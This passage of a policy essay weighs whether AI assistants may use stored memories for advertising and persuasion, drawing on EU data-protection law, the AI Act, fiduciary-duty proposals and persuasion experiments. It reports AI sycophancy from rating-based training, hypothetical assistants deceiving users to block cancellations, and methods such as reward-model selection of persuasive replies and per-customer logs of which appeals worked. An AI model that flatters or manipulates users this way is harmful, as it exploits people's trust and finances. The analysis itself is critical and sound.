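OpenAI already promotes its paid plans by other means. When people on the free plan without ads reach their message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn ads back on. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, the company told users in the United States in April 2026 that it would use cookies to promote its products on other websites. It also said that it does not share conversations with its marketing partners, but that leaves open whether OpenAI might use the chats for its own sales. The promotion entry in its European policy does not list chats, which suggests that OpenAI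 itself sees a difference between using Marta's chats to help her and using them to sell to her.

### The sponsor's mattress

ITIF responds to worries about advertising by arguing that AI personalisation is becoming "assistive rather than merely promotional". People use assistants to draft documents and organise their schedules, so in its view influencing what they buy is a smaller part of the value. Assistants may well be doing more practical work for people, but the largest of them has also become an advertising business. ITIF published its argument in May 2026, three months after OpenAI began testing ads. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and the latest expansion brought the total to 89 countries.

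More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI defends ads partly by pointing out that they help fund the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. This is a good argument for having ads but a weaker one for using Marta's past conversations to choose them, because generic ads, like those OpenAI first ran in Europe, also bring in money, though presumably less.

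Another defence is that the ads themselves help users. People often turn to ChatGPT while comparing options, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that ads can introduce products that "fit naturally with what they're trying to do". Marta sleeps badly and might be glad of a new mattress. But she is also trying to pay off two credit cards, and an assistant that took that goal seriously might advise her to buy nothing, while the sponsor is paying for the chance to sell her a mattress.

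In March 2026 OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. Even a sound measure of trust would miss people who were swayed by an ad but noticed nothing wrong.

OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep ads out of the answers, which it says it optimises for what is most helpful to the user. That makes sense only if users expect answers to serve their interests. The same expectation supports the case for tailoring the explanation and the coaching, but not a sponsor's pitch. ICLE is enthusiastic about personalisation but accepts this limit. It names purpose limitation as the guiding principle and allows that people may reasonably object to unrelated or unexpected uses of their data. ICLE could therefore object to the mattress pitch because Marta mentioned her sleep for another reason. ITIF would ask instead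 whether the pitch did harm, for example by taking advantage of her poor sleep, since it accepts that regulators should act against systems that exploit vulnerable users or hide important information.

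## The view that persuasion is a separate purpose needing its own permission

People who think persuasion needs a separate permission object to more than the mattress pitch. They accept that Marta asked for personalised help and that good help takes account of her debts. But they don't think this permits the company to steer her, because "personalisation" describes what the company does without stating its purpose.

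### Personalisation as a means

If a company asked for Marta's phone number for the purpose of "telephoning", she would know how it meant to reach her, but not whether to expect a delivery notice or a sales call. "Personalisation" likewise describes a method without giving the aim. In all four of her cases, the application fetches stored notes and the model writes text to fit them. But depending on the case, the company may want her to understand interest, pay off her cards, keep paying for the assistant or buy a mattress.

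Data protection law requires a company to state its purpose for processing personal data. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (January 2024), a joint work of philosophy and law, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe the stated purpose as the reference point for judging whether processing is necessary and how long it may last. A vague purpose makes that judgement impossible. If the company's purpose is to explain compound interest, its staff can tell that the assistant doesn't need the note about Marta's sleep. If the purpose is to personalise her experience, almost any note might help, so staff have no basis for ruling any out.

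The Article 29 Working Party said in its 2013 opinion that a vague or general purpose will usually fail the requirement to be specific unless the organisation adds detail. Its examples were improving users' experience, marketing, IT security and future research. The first is very close to the personalisation purpose in OpenAI's European policy. OpenAI does add examples, but they would not lead Marta to expect that the company might use her worries about money to choose a reason for her to keep paying.

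A company's list of how the assistant may use a note needs a new entry only where the aim changes in a way that might affect what Marta tells the assistant. Short steps and household sums can share an entry, since both serve her wish to understand. A company could object that listing every use would take hundreds of entries and Marta would read none of them, but this list would be much shorter. If the company wrote "we may use what you tell us about your worries to persuade you to keep your subscription", she could decide to keep her debts to herself. A company that would hesitate to publish that sentence probably suspects that its customers do not expect the practice.

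This argument shows that persuasion can be a separate purpose, but not that the company needs separate permission for it. A new use may not need separate permission if it passes the GDPR's compatibility test.

### What regulators have said about assistants

The clearest official support for narrow purposes is *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS advises those institutions to define a purpose for each processing operation. In a recruitment example, it separates three purposes for one language model: training it on public text to write about many subjects, fine-tuning it on past recruitment data, and using it to help staff screen and interview applicants. The EDPS concedes that a purpose is harder to define while developers are still building an open-ended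 model, but still expects an institution to specify the model's type, its intended capabilities and whatever is already known about its use.

Under this approach, a company could not justify a broad purpose by saying that its assistant can do many things. But the EDPS mainly separates purposes by stage of development, and all four of Marta's cases occur after the assistant's release. The section on purpose limitation doesn't mention persuasion, and the guidance is for EU institutions, not for OpenAI or Google.

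The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) come closer to Marta's situation. They interpret the modernised Convention 108 for systems built on language models. In the draft of 12 May, the committee responsible for the convention counted personalisation and A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions of a product on different users, among "secondary uses of data". It warned of inadequate controls, information and consent for such uses. It also warned that companies may reuse data from one limited context for behavioural prediction or personalisation, beyond what people reasonably expect.

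The case for a separate permission does not require treating all personalisation as secondary. Doing so is also hard to defend when the assistant remembers that Marta asked for short explanations.

The same draft discusses "intention-predictive" systems, which continuously model what people intend, feel and are likely to do next. The committee contrasts them with older profiling, which people may experience as stereotyping. An intention-predictive assistant may seem understanding or companionable while making it harder for people to see how it analyses or influences their behaviour. The committee cites a study that combined several kinds of data to predict which products shoppers would choose, and improved accuracy by 43% for sports goods at Walmart. However, a system that can predict a purchase cannot necessarily cause one.

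The committee names nudging and manipulation as risks and recommends safeguards against "manipulative processing". It does not say that persuasion is a separate purpose or needs its own permission. A different Council of Europe note mentions "persuasive or manipulative" purposes, but it concerns freedom of expression and AI's effect on public information.

PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026) reports that the committee's revised draft of 26 August would have companies leave persistent memory off by default, unless continuity serves a specified purpose and they have suitably reduced the risks. That rule fits well with the argument about means and ends, because it requires companies to have a reason for remembering. It would also put pressure on Google, which switches Gemini's Memory on by default in Europe.

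The guidelines would explain existing duties without adding new ones, even if the committee adopts them. The committee scheduled a plenary meeting for 17 to 19 November, but the agenda PPC Land described did not commit it to adopting the text on a particular date. Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the May version, recommends reading that draft as "a structured warning", which seems about right.

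In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has expressed interest in personalised AI but has not taken a position on persuasion. Brandstätter (2026), in *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says*, reported an official as saying that the regulator was interested in how chatbots gather and use data about individuals over time. Later in May, the ICO (2026) announced further work over the coming year to ensure that consumers trust AI innovation. An undated ICO page, *Personalised AI*, describes systems whose outputs are "designed to be useful for specific users". A sales pitch designed to benefit a mattress maker fits that description poorly, but the ICO wrote it to describe the technology, not to limit its use.

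### Extending the limit to trained models

A purpose limit on Marta's notes would not cover everything a company can learn from her. If the company trains a model on her conversations, what the model learned may remain after she deletes them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want purpose limitation to apply to trained models as well as to data.

In their example, researchers at a university hospital collect voice recordings from psychiatric patients, who volunteer in order to improve diagnosis and treatment. The researchers train a model that can predict depression or anxiety from speech, and they anonymise both the recordings and the model. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on the voices of people who phone its hotline. The GDPR does not prevent the hospital from handing over an anonymous model. It does apply when the insurer analyses a particular caller, but it gives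 callers little protection in practice, because people who want insurance may have little choice but to agree.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would allow developers and companies to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data were anonymous. Under these rules, the insurer could not use the hospital's model or train its own on the patients' recordings.

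They would enforce these rules partly through registration. Before training a model, a developer would have to assess what others might use it for, including uses the developer did not intend. If any of those uses were high-risk, the developer would register the model in a public database. The developer would also need to wait for a regulator's decision before publishing such a model openly. The regulator could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model and lets approved users send it queries.

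For AI assistants, the proposal would cover persuasion that a company learns from one group of users and uses on another. Suppose the company trains a model on thousands of conversations about household budgets, including Marta's, together with records of who renewed. The model learns which replies tend to keep customers who are anxious about money. The company removes the names, and a year later the assistant uses what it learned on Tomas, a new customer it has no notes on. Deleting Marta's file would not help Tomas, who has no file of his own to delete. Under the proposed rule, the company could not use the model to sell Tomas a renewal if it had collected the conversations only to help people with their budgets.

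Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier make a similar point about advertising, though they do not discuss persuasive assistants. They argue that students and users of health services cannot be assumed to expect a model trained on their data to help place personalised advertisements.

Their proposal depends on how precisely the company words its original purpose. If the company collected the budget conversations "to improve our services", it could argue that a model which retains more customers is an improvement. The second rule would also make it very hard to train a general language model, because developers would have to prove the original purpose of vast amounts of web text that people wrote for countless reasons. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier later soften the rule by allowing reuse for "compatible purposes". But they criticise the GDPR for letting companies judge compatibility for themselves, so they would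 need a regulator to do it.

They also have little faith in consent, because people who need insurance, a job or a flat may have to agree to whatever the other side asks. Their work therefore gives more support to treating persuasion as a separate purpose than to the idea that Marta's permission would make it acceptable. Whether such consent would be valid under European law is a separate question.

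### Whether anyone can draw the line

The main objection is that all clear communication persuades. If the assistant explains plainly how interest builds up on Marta's two cards, she will probably pay off the more expensive one first. The assistant also has to present the facts in some order, and that order may affect what she does. A rule that required permission for persuasion would require it for nearly every good answer.

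The objection does show that sentences can't be sorted into informative and persuasive ones by their wording. The truthful reminder that Marta opened the budget planner twenty times last month could help her decide whether to cancel, or it could be the line most likely to stop her from leaving.

Supporters can reply that the line depends on what goal the company optimises the assistant for, and whose goal it is. One way to test this is to change the facts, for example by supposing that Marta had opened the planner only once. An assistant meant to help her decide would still tell her, since it bears on whether the subscription is worth the money, while one meant to keep her subscribed would drop the planner and look for another argument. The same test works for the explanation of interest, which succeeds if she understands it, whatever she then does about her cards.

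This reply fits the Working Party's position that regulators should judge an organisation by the purpose it actually pursues. It also makes the demand for permission much narrower. The company would need to ask Marta before using her data to move her towards its own goal or a sponsor's, but not before the assistant explained interest or reminded her of a goal she had set. Supporters can therefore agree with ITIF about most ordinary help.

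But companies don't always write down their goals. Suppose the company tests two versions of the assistant and keeps the one whose users renew more often. After several rounds, the assistant may have become good at discouraging cancellations, though no one ever instructed it to sell anything. The rule must therefore count what the company measures when it chooses between versions as part of its goal. Otherwise the company could avoid the rule by using tests instead of instructions to make the assistant more persuasive.

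Marta's goals can be unclear too. If she asks how to apply to a lender that turns out to be fraudulent, the assistant should warn her even though she asked only for the form. The warning is easy to justify because she presumably wants a real loan. Unrequested advice about her sleep is harder to justify this way, and under a strict version of the test the assistant should ask before starting to coach her. But requiring an assistant to get permission before urging someone in immediate danger to seek help would be absurd. Supporters need an exception for emergencies, and they have to accept some judgement about what a request implies.

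When the company and Marta want the same thing, a regulator would have to look at cases where the company's interests and the subscriber's differ, such as what the assistant tells subscribers who hardly use the service. Marta could not do this from her own conversation, because she would need to know what the assistant told other people, what instructions it had, and which results the company used to choose that version of it.

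## The view that the law should limit the persuasion, not the data

Even if the company behind Marta's assistant kept to a strict purpose limit, the assistant could mislead Tomas, the new customer it has no notes on. When he tries to cancel, it might falsely tell him that he will lose every budget he has made. The company needs no profile of him to use this lie, because it would work on anyone with a budget. Experiments have found that language models can change people's minds without knowing anything about them.

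A purpose limit can also fail to protect Marta. If an assistant coaches her by exaggerating what her creditors can do, it manipulates her even though it uses her data for the purpose she intended.

Some people therefore want the law to regulate how an assistant persuades, whatever information it uses. On this view, the company may pursue its own interests, as any shop may, if it does so fairly. It could give Marta true and relevant reasons to stay, but it could not lie to her or time its offer for a night when she can't sleep.

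### Two bans in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act already takes this approach to the most harmful cases. Two of the practices it bans in Article 5 concern influence on people's behaviour, and both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

A regulator must establish every condition in Article 5(1)(a). The AI system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Their aim or effect must be to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

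The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even where nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have planned it. The ban could therefore reach a company whose assistant became misleading only through repeated testing for renewals.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban doesn't require deception or any other particular technique, so even an accurate message could breach it. But it applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

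The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, interpret these conditions but do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is. The guidelines list persuasive messages tailored with someone's personal data as a possible form of manipulation if they lead to significant harm. Heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. A company that exploited loneliness might still breach the ban on manipulation.

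The harm condition keeps many forms of influence outside the Act's prohibition. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, lists the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm. They include AI companions designed to be engaging, if they use no manipulative or deceptive practices, and systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Subliminal messages bypass a smoker's judgement even if the smoker welcomes the result, so the Act permits some manipulation as long as it does no significant harm.

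National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this system "highly fragmented and decentralized" in the opening article of its series on the bans. The Commission recommends judging each case in its context, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Much therefore depends on future decisions, and neither ban has yet produced a prominent case that shows how much financial harm is significant.

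### The subscription and the mattress under the bans

If the assistant falsely tells Marta that cancelling will wipe out her repayment plan, it deceives her, and she may well stay subscribed because of it. Significant harm is harder to establish. If the subscription costs €20 a month and she keeps it for another year, she loses €240, which matters to someone with card debt but may not count as significant. A regulator could argue that thousands of customers lost the same amount, since Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to a group.

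If the assistant says nothing false but plays on her worry about money, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities seems a better fit. But owing money on two cards may not be the kind of economic situation the Act covers. The harm is no greater than before, and Article 5(1)(b) does not mention harm to a group.

Buying the mattress could do more damage. If it costs €1,200 and Marta puts it on a card that charges 20% a year, she will owe about €240 in interest after a year unless she pays some of it off. An assistant that recommends the mattress as its own choice and hides the sponsor's payment deceives her about the reason for the advice. Even so, this case is far milder than the Commission's example of exploitation, in which a system targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in desperate financial trouble.

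A labelled ad below the answer would probably be lawful under both bans. Under the guidelines, AI-personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative if it complies with Article 5, the GDPR, consumer law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. So even under a ban on conduct, whether an ad is lawful depends partly on whether the company was allowed to use the data.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a consumer law, bans misleading and aggressive selling even when it causes no significant harm. Such a practice is generally illegal if it is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision she would not otherwise have taken. The false warning about Marta's repayment plan would very likely be illegal on that ground, whether the assistant gave it to her or to Tomas. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls consumer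 law a "safety net" for cases that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act do not cover (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, 2026).

### A duty of loyalty

Some American scholars would require more of the company than fair dealing. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that many online companies should owe their users a similar but lighter duty, because users have to trust these companies with personal information and have little way to check what the companies do with it.

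*A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (2016), by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, gives the example of a map service, which should not tell a driver that a route is the best one just because a pancake restaurant along it has paid for the traffic. The assistant that recommends a mattress for a fee does much the same thing.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies from processing data or designing technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. In *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022), they suggested adding specific rules for the activities, including persuasion, in which companies have the most opportunity to serve themselves. Because the duty covers design as well as data, it could protect Tomas too.

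Richards and Hartzog want a duty of loyalty to take privacy law beyond its reliance on notice and consent. Even if Marta ticked a box allowing the company to use her conversations for personalised offers, the company would be disloyal if its assistant used her fear of debt to keep her paying for a service she hardly opened, or recommended the mattress because of the fee. A client can sometimes agree to a lawyer's conflict of interest, but only after the lawyer has explained it, and Marta would learn very little from a tick box. Those who want a separate permission for persuasion, by contrast, might accept either pitch if Marta had specifically agreed to it.

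Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising has interests that conflict with its users'. A duty light enough to permit that business, they said, would leave the main problem in place. They also worried that the proposal would distract lawmakers from the power of the largest platforms.

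Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so they would have to respect a legal duty to users. This answers the point about shareholders, but leaves unclear how much advertising a company loyal to its users could carry and who would decide what is best for Marta. She might sleep better on a new mattress and think that worth a few more months of debt.

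### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU is pursuing rules on conduct through consumer law. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive, keep its substance and add rules for digital services. It is still a proposal, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the day after the proposal was published that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

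The draft would make it easier to challenge the subscription pitch. Four legal scholars point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A regulator could then examine how the assistant persuaded Marta to stay, even though she bought nothing new.

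Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its blacklist of ten practices includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If Marta says she wants to cancel, the assistant could presumably offer one honest reason to stay, but offering a fourth after three refusals would be risky. The word "operating" seems broad enough to cover an assistant's replies, though a company might object that the article is about buttons and menus, not sentences written by a language model. The legislators could usefully state that replies are covered.

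The draft does less about personalised persuasion. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if they use special-category data, or if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. If Marta's bad nights count as health data, the company could not use them to target the mattress ad, but her debts would not have this protection. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment favoured an option that included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that the draft is too soft on personalised advertising.

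Article 13 would restrict personalised prices that are likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers, again only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty whom it is dealing with. That condition might protect a shop that knows little about its customers, but a company whose assistant had saved a note about Marta's debts would find it harder to claim that it didn't know.

Marta would also have to count as vulnerable. The draft extends the term to people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, is less satisfied. She argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that money trouble, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.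 Marta is short of money and sleep, but a regulator might not find either problem grave enough.

Article 17 would mostly require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models.

Children may get stronger protection. In September the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require AI companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would govern how an assistant behaves, whatever data it holds. Roeingh (2026) asks in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time.

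### The case for acting earlier

Supporters of data limits see the same difficulty in most rules on conduct. To prove under the AI Act that the assistant manipulated Marta, a regulator would have to show that she would otherwise have cancelled and that staying significantly harmed her or was likely to. Marta may not know why she stayed. Under a purpose limit, the regulator would need to show only that the company used the note about her debts to sell to her, even if the pitch failed. The company would also have to decide what the note was for before its assistant used it.

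Experience with consumer law gives this argument some support. BEUC cites a study the Commission published in 2022, which found at least one "dark pattern", a deceptive or manipulative design, in 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The directive was already 17 years old. Domínguez de Olazábal says existing law often already prohibited such designs, but requiring regulators to prove unfairness through complex assessments did little to stop them. She favours clear bans on particular practices, though, so her criticism applies more to vague standards than to rules on conduct in general.

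Ireri argues for precautions, citing a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The suit alleges that an assistant's memory feature stored intimate details about him and built a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri accepts that it is hard to establish whether memory features cause such harm, but still wants transparency and meaningful consent at a minimum.

Privacy campaigners wanted the Digital Fairness Act to limit the data as well. In April, *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), by the US digital rights group EFF, called for a ban on charging people extra to avoid tracking and for legal recognition of browser signals that automatically refuse it. On the day the proposal was published, Dachwitz argued in *Eine verpasste Chance* (2026) that it still left consumers unprotected against tracking and the trade in their data.

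Limits on data have also failed in practice. Regulators usually discover breaches after the fact, and companies can make consent a nuisance. Domínguez de Olazábal recalls that companies made cookie banners tedious to get through, and that the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law. A purpose limit can prevent misuse only if companies follow it without waiting for a regulator to enforce it.

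### Using both kinds of rule

Lawmakers can limit both the data and the persuasion, and the Digital Fairness Act already does so in a small way. Article 12 is part of a law on commercial conduct, but it rules out the use of certain data. A purpose limit could also make manipulation easier to prove. If the company had to record which notes the assistant fetched and why, a regulator could see that the assistant looked up Marta's debts just before it urged her to stay. In Tomas's case there would be no such note, so the regulator would have to rely on the rule against deception.

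The combination can go wrong if a company uses compliance with one rule as an excuse for breaking the other. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that compliance with the GDPR can help show compliance with the AI Act's bans. GDPR compliance is reasonable evidence of how carefully a company handles data, but a false offer to Marta would still be false even if she had validly consented to personalised offers.

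The two aims can also conflict. A rule that protects only vulnerable people gives the company a reason to find out who is vulnerable, by collecting or inferring the facts that a data limit is supposed to restrict. To avoid this, Articles 12 and 13 state that traders need not process extra personal data to identify minors or vulnerable consumers. In the subscription example, it would be simpler to ban pressure on anyone who tries to cancel, since the company could obey that rule without knowing who was in debt.

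## Does knowing the user make an assistant more persuasive?

A rule against using Marta's data to persuade her makes her harder to influence only if the data would make the assistant more persuasive. If the assistant could talk her out of cancelling just as easily without the note about her debts, the rule would still respect her wishes about the note, but it wouldn't protect her from being persuaded. Experiments with nearly 80,000 people, most of them in one study of political opinions, have tested whether personal information makes an assistant more persuasive. The results conflict, partly because the researchers gave their assistants very different information.

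### From a stored note to a tailored pitch

The simplest way to use personal data is to put facts about the user into the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes an answer. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, did this for an experiment on investment advice. They listed facts about each person, including age group, occupation, household income and values, and instructed the model to tie every reply to at least one concrete fact about the person's life. They wrote the values as plain preferences, such as "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Marta's company could do the same with the notes it already holds.

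A long history won't fit in a prompt, so the application has to choose what to include. A search for notes that resemble the current question may miss the most useful ones, because the message that best predicts how Marta will respond to a renewal offer may not mention subscriptions. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, built a system to find such messages. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give an award to comments that change their mind. For each new post, the researchers had an average of 784 earlier posts and comments by the same person.

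Their system uses three models. The first reads the new post and writes a search query about the person's likely values or experiences, such as whether she puts individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare. The second condenses the posts the search finds into a short profile. The third uses the profile to predict whether a particular comment will change her mind. The researchers trained the first two models to write queries and profiles that made this prediction more accurate.

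With Llama 3.3 70B making the prediction, the system's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 33% without a profile to 47% with one. The gains were smaller with two other models, from 35% to 40% and from 25% to 28%. But with GPT-4o mini, three older ways of summarising a person's history more than halved the score compared with using no history. Park and colleagues tested only whether a system can predict persuasion, not whether it can persuade anyone. Still, a company with a good predictor could have its assistant draft several replies and send Marta the one most likely to persuade her.

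Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method on real people. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. In some conversations the reward model also received details about the person, including age, education and party, so two people might get different replies from the same set of drafts.

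The same researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, roughly half of which came with details about the person. A company could also use such a model to persuade customers like Tomas.

A company could also record which appeals have worked on each customer. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for selling motor insurance renewals. It stores a summary of each year's conversation, estimates of the customer's trust and price sensitivity, a running score for each type of appeal, and a log of the haggling from opening price to final offer. The developers also have the model draft three replies at each turn of past conversations. GPT-5 picks the most persuasive reply and explains why it suits the customer. At the next renewal, the application adds the most relevant explanations to the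 prompt, without changing the model's parameters.

In Marta's case, the record might show that a reminder about the budget planner failed in March and a discount worked in June. The note about her debts can help with a repayment plan as well as a sales pitch, but a record of which pitches worked on her has hardly any use except selling to her. A company would struggle to argue that it kept such a record to help her.

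The evidence that this system works is weak. Kirti and colleagues tested it on 60 invented customers, whose dialogues came mostly from language models, and had another model score how persuasive the replies were. With a small model, the system scored 4.10 out of 5, against 3.25 for the same model with no memory. With a stronger model, it scored 4.74, barely above the 4.68 of a general-purpose memory system. When any one part of the memory was removed, the small model scored lower than it did with no memory, which is odd if each part simply adds useful knowledge. Human raters also preferred the full system, but these results don't show that it would persuade real customers to buy insurance.

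### Influence as a side effect

All these methods involve a decision to persuade, but an assistant can also become more influential because its developer trained it to please. Companies collect users' ratings of answers and train models to produce the kind that rate well. People tend to like agreement, so this training can lead to sycophancy, which means that a model tends to tell users what they want to hear.

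In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

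Memory could plausibly have this effect because it gives the assistant more to agree with. If Marta complained in March that her bank had caused her debts, an assistant that remembered the complaint could repeat it to her in June as fact. Sycophancy strengthens what Marta already believes, whereas the subscription pitch moves her towards what the company wants. But the two can coincide. If she is half inclined to keep her subscription, an agreeable assistant will help her find reasons to stay, even though no one at the company told it to sell anything.

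*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reviews research in which several models gave more sycophantic personal advice than people did, and such advice made users less inclined to be considerate in conflicts with others. In the study's own pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense. The researchers had not planned this and had to rewrite the model's instructions to stop it.

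The experiments described below concern deliberate tailoring. None of them measured how much memory adds to sycophancy.

### Political opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political position on a 100-point scale, and most then talked to a language model that tried to move them towards a particular side. Afterwards they rated the position again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition.

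The researchers tested personalisation in three ways. They put the person's opening rating and written explanation of it into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave those details to the reward model. Together, the three methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Their effects were similar in size, and none exceeded 1 point in any study. Most of the other changes the researchers examined had larger effects.

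| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all three methods together | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26, not distinguishable from zero |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, on open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, on commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
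| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

Personalisation seems to have had little effect in this comparison, although the reward model did not add much more on commercial models. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than any psychological technique the researchers tried, and required no information about the person. However, when the newer GPT-4o received this instruction, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78% to 62%. These results favour limits on persuasion over limits on data, because the company could use the same instruction, and make the same inaccurate claims, with both Marta and Tomas.

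Personalisation had a small effect, but even the assistant without personal details could respond to what people said during the conversation, so the experiment measured only what the extra information added. That information was fairly limited, consisting of a rating, a short explanation and some demographic and political facts. The strongest models in the study dated from early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of personal details.

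In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and others had people debate either GPT-4 or another person online. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 shifted opinions more often than human debaters did when it had its opponent's sociodemographic profile. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. To measure what the profile adds, researchers must compare the same assistant with and without it.

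### A flood barrier and three shares

Two experiments from 2026 made that comparison outside politics and reached opposite results.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and answered again. The assistant always used the same arguments, but for half the participants it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied the assistant's tone, with a warm version that praised questions and used emojis.

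The plain assistant, which had a neutral tone and no tailoring, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point confidence scale, but with both it was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. Tailoring and warmth had no detectable effect on people's decisions. With every assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

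Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may have revealed an intent to persuade, or that the analogies diluted the arguments. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer but contained no more information about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tailoring can fail to help than that it generally does harm.

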